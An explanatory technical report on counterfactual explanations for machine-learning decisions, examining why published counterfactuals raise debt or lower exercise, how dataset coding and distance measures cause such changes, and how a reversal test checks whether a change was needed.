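# Counterfactual explanations that contradict domain knowledge: why they arise and what they show

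## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what does it mean for one to contradict domain knowledge?

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a model's decision by describing a similar case that the model would have decided differently. Lenders, hospitals and employers use models, most of them trained on past records, to score people and make decisions based on those scores. A model computes the score from facts about the person, called features, such as income, age and outstanding debt. The computation may involve millions of numbers, and a rejected applicant would learn little from reading them. A counterfactual explanation describes only the model's inputs and outputs.

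Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, gave the idea its usual form. In their example, a person with an annual income of £30,000 is refused a loan and told that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. In general, a counterfactual explanation states that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned another score if those variables had taken other values and all others had stayed constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Wachter and colleagues wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a better result next time. An odd counterfactual causes trouble when people use it as a guide to action. An applicant told that more debt would have brought approval would naturally read this as advice to borrow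 more.

In this report, the original input is the query, the altered version is the counterfactual, and the algorithm that searches for the counterfactual is the explainer, which is separate from the model. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) observe in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that most explainers look for the closest input with a different outcome. These explainers differ mainly in what they count as close.

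### How an explainer searches

For a query x and a desired score y′, the explainer of Wachter and colleagues looks for an altered input x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, which stays fixed during the search. The squared term measures how far the score of x′ is from the desired score, d measures how far x′ is from the query, and λ sets the weight of the squared term. The explainer solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target. This search can settle on a local optimum, so they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, write the same idea as a constrained problem, which is to find the nearest input that gets a different decision. The search can also be restricted to realistic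 inputs. In both versions, income and debt are just numbers, and no term encodes that less debt is supposed to be better.

A great deal hangs on the distance d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, and asked what would bring each student's prediction to the average. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With the squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared differences in raw units, the counterfactual had an exam score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, an impossible figure. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so a large jump in grades looked small. Their preferred distance adds up absolute differences and divides each one by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature usually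 varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

With this distance, the counterfactual for the same network and student kept the grade average at 2.7 and had an exam score of 34.9. Using absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation shorter.

Both distances treat features one at a time. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021), one of several works on credit that object to this, argues that a search which ignores correlations can produce unrealistic applicants, and adds a term based on the Mahalanobis distance. The squared form of this distance is (x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′), where Σ now stands for the table of variances and covariances of the features. Suppose that income and debt, each in units of its standard deviation, have a correlation of 0.8. Raising income by one unit and leaving debt alone gives a squared distance of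 about 2.8. Raising both by one unit gives only 1.1, while raising income by one unit and lowering debt by one unit gives 10. By this measure, an applicant who earns more and owes more is nearer to the query than one who only earns more, regardless of how debt affects the model's output.

### What counts as a good counterfactual

Researchers judge counterfactuals by a fairly settled list of criteria. In the account of Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the main ones are these:

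- Validity: the model gives the counterfactual the desired decision.
- Closeness, or similarity: the counterfactual lies near the query under the chosen distance.
- Sparsity: few features change.
- Plausibility: the counterfactual resembles real cases in the data.
- Actionability: a person could carry out the changes, which rules out a lower age or a different ethnicity.

The first criteria for counterfactual explanations were validity, closeness and sparsity. Explainers designed to meet only these criteria often return changes that flip the decision but mean nothing to a human reader, much like adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model). Sokol and colleagues describe the later criteria as a response to that problem.

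None of the five criteria measures whether an expert would call a change an improvement. Actionability comes closest because it allows one-way rules, but a rule that age can only rise describes what can happen to a person, not what helps them. Plausibility is easier to mistake for expert agreement. The benchmark library *CEL* (2026) measures it as the counterfactual's likelihood under a statistical model of the data. If well-paid people with large mortgages are common in the records, a counterfactual that raises both income and debt can score very well.

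### Three questions in one piece of advice

The statement "With less debt, you would have got the loan" combines three questions, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

| Question | What it concerns | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score rise when the debt entry falls and every other entry stays the same? | The model | Running the model again on the altered entry |
| Do borrowers with less debt repay more often? | The data | Comparing repayment records |
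| Would this applicant become more likely to repay by paying off debt? | The world | An experiment, or assumptions about causes |

A counterfactual explanation describes only the model. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such statements describe the beliefs of whoever or whatever makes the decision, and that these beliefs "need not reflect reality". Their example is a person who trusts someone for being a Capricorn. It is true that the trust would vanish if the birthday were different, whether or not star signs have anything to do with honesty.

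Readers mistake explanations of a model for findings about the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) documents this mistake in business research, where researchers present a result about how a *prediction* varies with a feature as a result about how the *outcome* varies with it. The two often agree because models learn from associations in data, but a model can also respond to a feature in ways the data do not support.

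An association in data does not by itself show what would happen if someone changed one of the variables. Kaddour and colleagues explain this with a lawn sprinkler and a slippery pavement. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains. Seeing the sprinkler on is therefore a clue about the season, and so about the rain, but switching it on by hand is not. As a result, the chance of a slippery pavement given that one sees the sprinkler running, p(s | d), differs from the chance given that one turns it on, p(s | do(d)). Debt could work the same way. Large debts may be a sign that earlier lenders judged someone safe, but borrowing more would not make that person safer.

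A model's decision can also change when the outcome it predicts does not. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) imagine a hospital that screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may be admitted while still infected. The paper calls changing the decision "acceptance" and changing the actual condition "improvement".

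This distinction is less clear for loans, because the bank's model itself decides who gets the money. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) discusses an applicant who learns that £5,000 more in salary and two pets would have secured a loan. This is correct by definition as a statement about how the bank decides, but it gives no reason to think that pets help anyone repay. Better accuracy would not solve this problem. In a second example from the same work, a model estimates a person's risk of stroke at 15 per cent, which is exactly right given the person's age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index. Choosing a treatment based on the weight the model gives each feature would still be a mistake, since changing one feature in reality may change the others too.

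### Expected directions and wrong-direction changes

Domain knowledge is represented here by an expected direction, which is the way someone who knows the field says a feature should change to improve the outcome. For a loan application, debt should go down and income up. For a person who wants to leave an overweight category, exercise should go up. A wrong-direction change is a change in a counterfactual that goes against the expected direction. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2026) includes examples from both settings, with debt rising to gain credit approval and physical activity falling to reach normal weight.

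Such a counterfactual "contradicts" domain knowledge only in a loose sense. The expert's claim is normally about the effect of one feature in the world, with the rest equal, while the counterfactual is about the model and often changes several features at once. Suppose it adds £10,000 to an applicant's income and £2,000 to their debt, and the model approves the altered applicant. The counterfactual is valid because the changes together lead to approval, which does not establish that the extra debt helped, or even that it did no harm. A loan officer who thinks debt is bad might well approve the same applicant.

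The conflict is sharper if the score rises when only debt increases. Even then, the expert can be right about repayment while the counterfactual accurately describes the model. In that case, the model does not judge applicants as the expert would.

### Three senses in which features "depend on each other"

Sanderson and colleagues suggested that the rise in debt reflected either "inconsistency in model learning" or "complex interdependencies among features". The second phrase could mean at least three things, each with different consequences.

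A relationship between two features can be an interaction, an association or a causal link. An interaction is a property of the model. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) defines it as the effect of one feature depending on the state of another. For example, an extra £1,000 of debt might lower a low earner's score by five points and a high earner's by one. An association is a property of the data, such as people with high incomes also tending to have large mortgages. A causal link is a property of the world. Kaddour and colleagues describe an applicant who follows a recommendation to earn more by changing jobs. The move resets the applicant's years of employment to zero, and the model rejects the application again.

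Interactions and associations between features can occur separately. A model that adds up its features has no interactions, however strongly the features are associated in the training data. When both are present, their effects can cancel out. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives an example in which the outcome is Y = X₁ + X₂ + c·X₁X₂. If c is zero and the two features are independent, each feature alone explains half of the variation in Y and the pair explains all of it. If c is √6 and the features have a correlation of 0.5, there is both an interaction and an association, but the figures are the same. Someone who looked only at how well each set of features predicts Y could not tell the two cases apart.

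When a counterfactual changes a feature in the wrong direction, the kind of dependence between features matters because each kind acts at a different point. An interaction can change how the trained model responds to an extra pound of debt. An association doesn't change that response, but it can affect what the model learns in training, or which counterfactual the explainer returns if its distance or plausibility term accounts for correlations. A causal link doesn't change the model's output for a given set of entries either. It matters for recourse, the actions by which a person can turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one, because changing one entry may also change others. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their method naively treats variables as independent, and defended the choice on the ground that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to lay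 people. That defence holds when a counterfactual is used to describe the model, which requires no causal assumptions, but it is much weaker when the counterfactual is used as advice.

### Where a wrong-direction change can come from

When debt goes up in a counterfactual, the model is only one possible cause. It may give a higher score for more debt, either for everyone or only for applicants with certain other features. Debt may also have risen because it tends to accompany income in the data, or because a causal model behind the recommendation treats it as a consequence of some other step. Or the explainer may have added the change unnecessarily, by stopping early, by starting from a random point and never moving debt back, or by favouring cases that look typical.

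The remaining possibility is that the explanation only seems to contradict domain knowledge because the reader has misunderstood the data or the domain. A column headed "prior default" may use 1 for a clean record. The outcome in the training data may be past approvals, which follow the habits of earlier loan officers, rather than repayment. Or the reader's expectation may be too simple. A first credit card adds to a person's debt, but it also starts the repayment record that a lender wants to see.

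## What happened in the published cases of rising debt and falling exercise?

The cases of rising debt and falling exercise both come from the paper in which Sanderson and colleagues introduced GradCFA, a method for explaining neural networks. They trained a network on each of three public datasets, picked one case from each and printed five counterfactuals for it. Debt rises in all five counterfactuals for a rejected credit applicant, and exercise falls in all five for a person another of the networks classed as overweight. They reported no such surprise for the third dataset, on fetal health.

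### The networks and the search

The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The credit dataset held 690 applications with 14 features, and the network sorted them into approvals and rejections. The obesity dataset held 2,111 records with 16 features and seven classes, from underweight to the third level of obesity. Sanderson and colleagues trained on 60 per cent of each dataset and kept 20 per cent for a final test. On that test, the credit network was right 82 per cent of the time and the obesity network 85 per cent.

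GradCFA searches for a whole set of counterfactuals at once, and looks for the set with the smallest loss:

L = L_val + 0.5 · (L_prox + L_spars + L_plaus + L_div) + L_cat

- L_val falls as the network gives the desired class a higher probability.
- L_prox measures the distance between the counterfactual and the query.
- L_spars counts the features that have changed.
- L_plaus measures the distance from the counterfactual to its nearest neighbours in the dataset.
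- L_div falls as the counterfactuals in the set become more different from one another.
- L_cat keeps categorical features, such as employment status, at legitimate values.

Sanderson and colleagues had rescaled each continuous feature to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and GradCFA draws its starting values at random from a normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation. The starting value for debt therefore does not depend on the applicant's own debt. GradCFA then repeatedly computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each feature changed slightly, and moves every feature in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss is still too high at the end, GradCFA adds random noise to the features that differ from the query and runs the search again. It returns the set with the lowest loss.

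L_prox pushes a feature that starts in the wrong place back towards its query value. L_spars should too, but it uses an indicator that is 1 if a feature has changed and 0 if it has not. The indicator is 1 whether debt is slightly or far above the query's value, so its gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. L_spars can still influence which finished set GradCFA keeps. When Sanderson and colleagues added it to a version with only L_val and L_prox, the share of features changed went from 19 to 16 per cent on the credit data and stayed at 25 per cent on the obesity data, although it fell from 51 to 31 per cent on the fetal data.

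L_plaus and L_div can both move a feature away from its value in the query. If a feature barely matters to the network, varying it makes the five counterfactuals differ with little effect on the prediction. GradCFA gives up some closeness to gain plausibility and diversity. On the credit data, its average distance from the query was 0.15, against 0.03 for the explainer of Wachter and colleagues, but it scored better on plausibility (0.37 against 0.56, where lower is better) and diversity (0.96 against 0.35). Users can also forbid changes in a given direction, but debt rises in every printed counterfactual, so no ban on increases can have applied to it here.

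### The credit example

These are the main rows for the rejected applicant, under the column names that Sanderson and colleagues used:

| Feature | Query | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 2.75 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| Prior default | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Employed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Years employed | 2.5 | 3.28 | 3.93 | 2.94 | 3.54 | 2.5 |
| Credit score | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
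| Income | 200.01 | 199 | 200 | 205 | 105 | 195 |
| Age | 34.14 | 28.55 | 33.44 | 35.34 | 37.26 | 46.75 |

Sanderson and colleagues thought the move into employment and the longer work history made sense, but found the rises in debt and prior default counterintuitive. They suggested two explanations, inconsistent learning and interdependence among features. The second would mean that the network accepts high debt and past defaults when other strong features compensate for them.

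Other changes could in principle compensate for a higher debt, but the fifth counterfactual makes that hard to believe in this case. The applicant is still unemployed, with the same 2.5 years of employment, but now has a slightly lower income, a prior default and almost three times the debt. The only other changes are in age, gender and driving licence. One of those three would have had to make up for both the default and the largest debt in the set. A simpler possibility is that a 1 in the prior-default column raises the network's score, so there was nothing to make up for.

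### Which changes the credit network needed

Another experiment in the paper helps separate these possibilities. Sanderson and colleagues held one feature at its query value, ran the search again on the test cases, and recorded validity, their term for the average probability that the network gave to the desired class.

| Feature held at its query value | Average probability of approval |
|---|---|
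| None | 0.78 |
| Years employed | 0.78 |
| Debt | 0.77 |
| Age | 0.76 |
| Income | 0.54 |
| Prior default | 0.37 |

GradCFA reached approval with almost the same confidence as before when debt was held fixed, but it failed to produce counterfactuals within the permitted number of steps when prior default was held fixed. The network's approval therefore appears to depend on the change in prior default but not on the change in debt.

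GradCFA also scores each feature's importance by averaging its gradient over the whole search. These scores agree, with prior default and income highest and debt among the lowest. But they keep only the size of the average gradient, not its sign, so they show that debt had little influence on the credit network but not whether more debt raised or lowered an applicant's score.

All these figures are averages over many applicants, and the printed applicant may not be typical. Holding income fixed makes the results much worse on average, yet income barely changes in the five printed counterfactuals. GradCFA changed 18 per cent of features on average across the credit test cases, but in the printed set, changes to categorical features alone make up 18 of the 70 entries (26 per cent).

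Holding debt fixed during a search is also different from removing the extra debt afterwards. A search that cannot change debt may reach approval another way, perhaps through a longer work history. A reversal test would show whether the first printed counterfactual needed its extra debt. It would return debt from 4.2 to 2.75, leave everything else unchanged, and run the network again. Sanderson and colleagues do not report this test for any of the printed rows. Settling the question would require running it on the same trained network, because a newly trained one might respond to debt differently.

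### What "debt" and "prior default" stand for

The original credit dataset has no columns named "debt" or "prior default". Quinlan (1987) explains in *Credit Approval*, the dataset's description in the public UCI Machine Learning Repository, that all names and values "have been changed to meaningless symbols" to protect confidentiality. The columns are labelled A1 to A16. A3, which later users call debt, holds numbers. A9, which they call prior default, holds the letters t and f. A16 records the bank's decision as a plus or a minus.

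The familiar feature names are later guesses. In *Predicting Credit Card Approvals*, a course project from 2020, Coster takes them from an online analysis by R. Kuhn and warns that they may be wrong. NYC Data Science Academy's *Credit Card Approval Analysis* uses much the same set. Some of the names imply implausible applicants, such as an approved 13.75-year-old with a driving licence, 1.75 years of employment and a prior default.

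The name "prior default" fits A9 especially badly. Coster dropped the 37 incomplete records and computed approval rates for the rest. The program's output shows that the bank approved 80 per cent of applicants where A9 was t and 6 per cent where it was f. If t means that the applicant has defaulted before, the bank approved defaulters far more often than other applicants. Coster's commentary reverses the rates, giving 6 per cent for applicants who had defaulted, as the name would suggest.

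Coster's software converted t to 1 and f to 0. Sanderson and colleagues very probably used the same coding, since a network that had learned the reverse could hardly have reached 82 per cent accuracy. If so, changing prior default from 0 to 1 moves the applicant from a group the bank nearly always rejected to one it mostly approved. The network had learned this pattern correctly, and the change looks backwards only because the column is called "prior default". Perhaps t marks a clean record, or perhaps A9 records something else. Other datasets have similar coding problems, but nobody outside the bank can check what this column means.

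A9 can also account for most of the network's accuracy. In Coster's project, a decision tree that used only A9 was about 85 per cent accurate. The credit network did no better with 14 features, although the comparison is rough because the test sets differ. In the printed example, the change in A9 alone might have been enough for approval.

The case of debt is less clear-cut. Coster found that approved and rejected applicants had quite similar values of A3, and that many applicants with a value of zero had been rejected. A logistic regression, which assigns each feature a single weight, gave A3 a small positive weight of 0.18, compared with 1.55 for credit score and 1.96 for income. If the credit network slightly favours higher values of A3, it is following the bank's past decisions, which would not count as inconsistent learning even if A3 really is debt. A3 also has weak positive correlations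 with the columns known as years employed (0.30) and credit score (0.27), so L_plaus could increase it when those features rise.

GradCFA's random starting values may also have contributed to the rise in debt. Debt (A3) averages 4.76 across the dataset, while the applicant's value of 2.75 is exactly the median. The starting values scatter around the average, so most of them are above the applicant's debt. The five printed debts average 4.9, close to the dataset average. But income also started from random values and ended very close to the applicant's income, relative to its wide spread in the data, so the search can evidently bring a feature back towards its original value. The random start could therefore explain why debt went up rather than down, but not why it stayed up.

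### The obesity example

Here are the relevant rows from the second example. Sanderson and colleagues don't give body mass index, so the last two rows are this report's calculations from the printed heights and weights, using the cut-offs described below.

| Feature | Query | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | 100.0 | 53.4 | 51.9 | 62.3 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| Height (m) | 1.75 | 1.68 | 1.72 | 1.65 | 1.66 | 1.65 |
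| Exercise frequency | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Network's class | Overweight level 1 | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Body mass index | 32.7 | 18.9 | 17.5 | 22.9 | 18.7 | 22.7 |
| Class by the index | Obesity | Normal | Underweight | Normal | Normal | Normal |

Sanderson and colleagues suggested that the network might link the two features, so that a large weight loss compensates for less exercise. Their experiment with fixed features gives this little support. Holding exercise at its query value made little difference to the average probability of the normal class, whereas holding weight fixed cut it from 0.76 to 0.18. As with debt, these averages do not prove that any one printed counterfactual would pass a reversal test.

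Exercise matters so little because of how the dataset was made. *Dataset for estimation of obesity levels based on eating habits* (Mendoza Palechor and de la Hoz Manotas, 2019) describes an anonymous online survey of people in Colombia, Peru and Mexico. The researchers computed each person's body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and used it to assign the class: below 18.5 is underweight, 18.5 to 24.9 is normal, 25 to 29.9 is overweight, and 30 or more is obesity.

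This rule does not use exercise. Two people of the same height and weight belong to the same class even if one trains every day and the other never does. An expert who expects more exercise to help is thinking of its effect on weight over time. The printed counterfactuals already include a lower weight, so by the dataset's rule, exercising more or less would not change the class. The lower weight is therefore not making up for any harm from exercising less. *Optimal probabilistic feature shifts for reclassification in tree ensembles* (2024), which uses the same data to study what influences obesity, leaves out height and weight because together they are so strongly related to the class.

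A trained network only approximates the rule, so it may still respond slightly to exercise, but little evidence supports any such response. The survey produced 485 records, and Mendoza Palechor and de la Hoz Manotas generated the other 77 per cent of the dataset with SMOTE, which creates artificial records by blending a real one with similar members of its class. These artificial records mostly repeat patterns in the original answers, including accidental ones, and add no new information about exercise. They also supply many of the neighbours that L_plaus treats as typical. They may inflate the network's test score too, since a test record can be a blend of training records.

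The body mass index also shows two errors in the labels. Sanderson and colleagues describe the query as overweight level 1, but its index of 32.7 means obesity. The network classed the second counterfactual as normal, so it is valid, but its index of 17.5 is underweight and the dataset's own rule would not class it as normal.

The network may also have misclassified the query, or the class numbers may have been mixed up. Sanderson and colleagues give the query's class as 2, and software often numbers classes alphabetically. Numbering the class names in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Estimation of Obesity Levels Based On Eating Habits and Physical Condition* (2019) this way would make class 2 Obesity Type I, which matches the index. However, the paper also reports that the average distance to a normal-weight counterfactual rises steadily from 0.21 for class 2 to 0.35 for class 6, as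 expected if the numbers follow increasing weight. Under alphabetical numbering, class 6 would be only overweight.

GradCFA also removed far more weight than the rule requires. A person 1.75 metres tall is overweight only above about 76.6 kilograms, but the counterfactuals weigh between 51.6 and 62.3. At the original height, the first, second and fourth would be underweight. Sanderson and colleagues remarked that the loss of height is at odds with lowering the body mass index, though reasonable alongside the lower weight. The loss of height brings the first and fourth counterfactuals into the normal range. So by the dataset's rule, the loss of height partly compensates for the loss of weight in this example, but exercise plays no part.

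## Can the smallest sufficient change include a step in the wrong direction?

The smallest change that gets an applicant approved can include a step in the wrong direction, such as taking on more debt. However, the closest counterfactual never raises debt if the model never rewards extra debt and the distance adds up the change in each feature separately. Sanderson and colleagues suggested that strong features compensated for the extra debt in their credit example. Compensation can explain why a model approves an applicant despite higher debt, but not why the debt rose, because the same applicant without the extra debt would be closer to the query and score at least as well.

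"Sufficient" here means sufficient for one applicant whose other entries stay the same. Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing explainers return changes that are sufficient only in this sense. In their example, a classifier suggests outings. If the weather changes from freezing to mild, it suggests the mountains instead of the cinema to a friend who likes climbing, but still suggests the cinema to a friend who likes reading.

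### The argument for monotone models

Let f be the model's score and t the threshold for approval. The query x scores below t, and x′ is a closest counterfactual, with a score of at least t. We code every feature so that its expected direction is upwards, for example by using minus debt instead of debt. Suppose that feature j moves the wrong way in x′, so x′ⱼ < xⱼ. Let x″ be x′ with feature j reset to xⱼ.

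1. The model is monotone in feature j, so raising that feature cannot lower the score: f(x″) ≥ f(x′) ≥ t. The model therefore approves x″.
2. The distance adds up feature by feature, and x″ has all the changes of x′ except the one in feature j. So d(x, x″) < d(x, x′).

This makes x″ a valid counterfactual that is nearer than x′, which contradicts the assumption that x′ was closest.

Suppose a score equals income minus half of debt, and an applicant needs one more point. Raising income by 1.5 and debt by 1 is enough, because the extra income makes up for the half point lost to debt. But if debt stays the same, raising income by 1 is enough, so a search for the smallest sufficient change would not raise debt.

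The proof holds even if the model is nonlinear or is not monotone in its other features. It works when distance is measured by absolute differences, by the number of changed features, or by Euclidean distance, whose square is a sum over features. It also applies to a feature that the model ignores, because restoring that feature's original value shortens the distance without changing the score.

Many interactions are also compatible with the result. For example, debt may lower a high earner's score less than a low earner's without raising anyone's score. "Complex interdependencies among features" could therefore make a closest counterfactual raise debt only if some applicants score *higher* with more of it.

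Step 1 uses an assumption that, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), readers of counterfactuals often make. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan and advises the applicant to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She would naturally assume that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough. In symbols, she assumes that f(x + λeⱼ) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0, where eⱼ stands for one unit of feature j. Step 1 is valid if this holds at the counterfactual, but the applicant cannot tell from the explanation whether it does. Günther and colleagues show a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, in which working more hours than the counterfactual specifies leads to another refusal.

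The result also requires the explainer to find a closest counterfactual and to be free to return x″. An explainer that returns only real records may have no record with the same income and the old debt. The proof assumes that any score above the threshold is acceptable, but a class such as normal weight has both a lower and an upper limit, so restoring one feature to its original value could overshoot the range.

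### Special cases in earlier work

Several papers use special cases of this argument. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) search for the lowest-cost set of actions that would change a linear model's decision. Their solver chooses each feature's new value from a grid, and every value has a cost. To save time, they drop all actions that "do not agree in sign" with the feature's weight. When each feature has a separate cost, this never excludes the lowest-cost solution, because such an action would add to the cost and lower the score.

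Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, prove a related result for all monotone models, with the number of changed features as the distance. Pushing each changed feature of a counterfactual as far as it will go in the expected direction changes no additional features, and the model still gives the desired decision. A search can therefore ignore the wrong direction and try only one extreme value per feature. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) concerns recourse that should remain valid after the model changes. One step in its proof that an algorithm finds the best recourse for linear models is that the algorithm never raises the cost without improving the score.

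### Irreducible explanations and the reversal test

The same conclusion follows without any distance if an explanation may contain only changes that it needs. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features E with two properties. Setting those features to values chosen in advance, such as the population average, changes the decision. Doing so for only some of them does not:

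C(I′(E)) ≠ c, and C(I′(E′)) = c for every smaller set E′ within E

Here c is the original decision, C is the system that makes it, and I′(E) is the applicant with the features in E set to their new values. The second property, irreducibility, means that no feature can be left out of E without losing the new decision. Moving an applicant with below-average debt to the average increases their debt. If the model is monotone in debt, so that more debt never helps, leaving out that increase cannot lose the approval, and an irreducible explanation never includes it. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) likewise defines an explanation as a set of features from which nothing can be removed.

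When distance is added up feature by feature, every closest counterfactual is irreducible, meaning it has no unnecessary changes, because undoing one would give a closer counterfactual. But Blanc and colleagues point out that an explanation with no unnecessary changes may not be the smallest one available.

The reversal test applies this idea to a single feature by restoring its original value and keeping the other changes. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sorts changes into three kinds by what happens when they are undone. Suppose a counterfactual changes five features, and the decision flips if feature 1 changes together with either feature 2 or both features 3 and 4.

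| Changed feature | Effect of putting it back | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The decision reverts | Necessary |
| 2, 3 or 4 | The decision stands, but can revert if others go back too | Part of a sufficient set |
| 5 | The decision stands, whatever else goes back | Spurious |

(The formula printed in the paper has "and" and "or" the wrong way round for these labels. As printed, changing feature 1 alone would flip the decision.)

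In a monotone model, a wrong-direction change is always spurious, because undoing it can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, whichever other changes remain.

Testing each feature separately is not enough to find an irreducible explanation. In the example, feature 2 or feature 3 can be put back alone without losing the new decision, but putting both back loses it. A better procedure tests the features in turn and leaves each one at its query value if the new decision stands. Starting with feature 2 leaves changes to features 1, 3 and 4, while starting with feature 3 leaves changes to features 1 and 2. One pass is enough if every remaining change helps or does nothing. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) similarly examines each feature once. In other models, two changes may be removable together but not separately, so a full check has to try every combination. With five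 changed features, that means testing 30 partly reversed versions of the counterfactual.

Unnecessary changes can badly distort a summary of many counterfactuals. Albini and colleagues trained models on two lending datasets and one census dataset, and used the 100 nearest suitable records as counterfactuals for each query. They ranked the features by how often they changed, then removed the unneeded changes and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. How often a feature changes is therefore poor evidence that the change was needed to alter the model's prediction, even if debt rises in five counterfactuals out of five.

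The reversal test should record the score as well as the decision, because a feature can affect the score without changing the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the score A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, where each feature is 0 or 1 and the system acts on a score of at least 1. With all three features at 1, the score is 22. Setting A₃ to 0 cuts the score to 2 but doesn't change the decision, and no irreducible explanation includes A₃. The Shapley value, a common measure of importance, is still higher for A₃ than for either of the other features. Similarly, a rise in debt that wasn't needed to change the decision could still have raised the score of an applicant who was already well above the threshold.

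The result is more conclusive if undoing the increase in debt makes the model refuse the applicant. The two versions of the applicant then differ only in debt, and the model approves the one who owes more. This proves that the model is not monotone in debt, regardless of how the explainer found the counterfactual.

### When the distance favours features that rise together

The argument for monotone models fails at step 2 if returning a feature to its original value increases the counterfactual's distance from the original input. This can happen with the Mahalanobis distance, because it is smaller for changes that follow the correlations in the data.

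For a linear score with weights w, the problem is to find the smallest change δ that raises the score by a required amount g:

minimise δᵀS⁻¹δ, subject to wᵀδ = g

S is the table of variances and covariances of the features. At the minimum, S⁻¹δ must be proportional to w, so δ must be proportional to Sw. Scaling it to give the required gain yields

δ = g · Sw / (wᵀSw)

Suppose income has weight 1 and debt has weight −0.5, both have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the applicant needs one more point. Then Sw = (1 − 0.4, 0.8 − 0.5) = (0.6, 0.3), and wᵀSw = 0.45. Dividing Sw by wᵀSw gives a rise of 1.33 in income and 0.67 in debt.

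*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) gives a closed formula for the smallest change under Euclidean distance. Here the result is g · w / ‖w‖² = (0.8, −0.4), so each feature moves in the direction of its weight. If distance is measured by absolute differences instead, the whole change goes into income, which yields more points per unit.

| Distance | Change in income | Change in debt | Points gained | Points gained with debt put back |
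|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | +0.80 | −0.40 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Absolute | +1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis | +1.33 | +0.67 | 1 | 1.33 |

The same model penalises debt in all three rows. In the last row, when the reversal test returns debt to its old value, the applicant's total gain is 1.33 points, more than enough for approval. The extra debt was unnecessary and lowered the score by a third of a point. But removing it raises the squared Mahalanobis distance from 2.2 to 4.9. The smallest sufficient change to income alone has a squared distance of 2.8, so the explainer selects the counterfactual with more debt.

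Each entry of Sw is the covariance of one feature with the score, so the counterfactual raises a feature if higher-scoring people in the data tend to have more of it. In this example, debt rises if its correlation with income exceeds 0.5, the ratio of the two weights. If the data follow a normal distribution, the changes of 1.33 and 0.67 equal the average differences between applicants whose scores are one point apart. The counterfactual reflects the fact that higher-scoring applicants owe more because they earn more, and it gives no evidence that the model rewards debt.

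Other ways of taking correlations into account can have the same effect. Artelt and Hammer (2021), in *Convex optimization for actionable & plausible counterfactual explanations*, choose an action and multiply it by the correlation matrix to get the resulting change. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022) describes a similar step with the covariance matrix. In the example above, the smallest action by absolute size is to raise income by 1.67, and the formula then adds 1.33 of debt. An applicant who saw only the action would not know that the calculation included more debt. Artelt and Hammer acknowledge that a correlation need not be causal, but consider it a better starting point than assuming features are independent. Even weak correlations, of at most 0.17, changed which measurement their method selected for one flower in a standard dataset.

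Approximations made for the solver can also affect whether the change includes a step in the wrong direction. Nguyen Thanh, Giang Thi Thu and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, explain loan refusals with a method called DACE. Squared terms are hard for its solver, so DACE factors S⁻¹ into UᵀU and sums the absolute values of the entries of Uδ. If U is upper triangular, the result can depend on the order of the columns. In the example above, listing income first gives (1, 0), which leaves debt unchanged, while listing debt first raises income by 1.67 and debt by 1.33.

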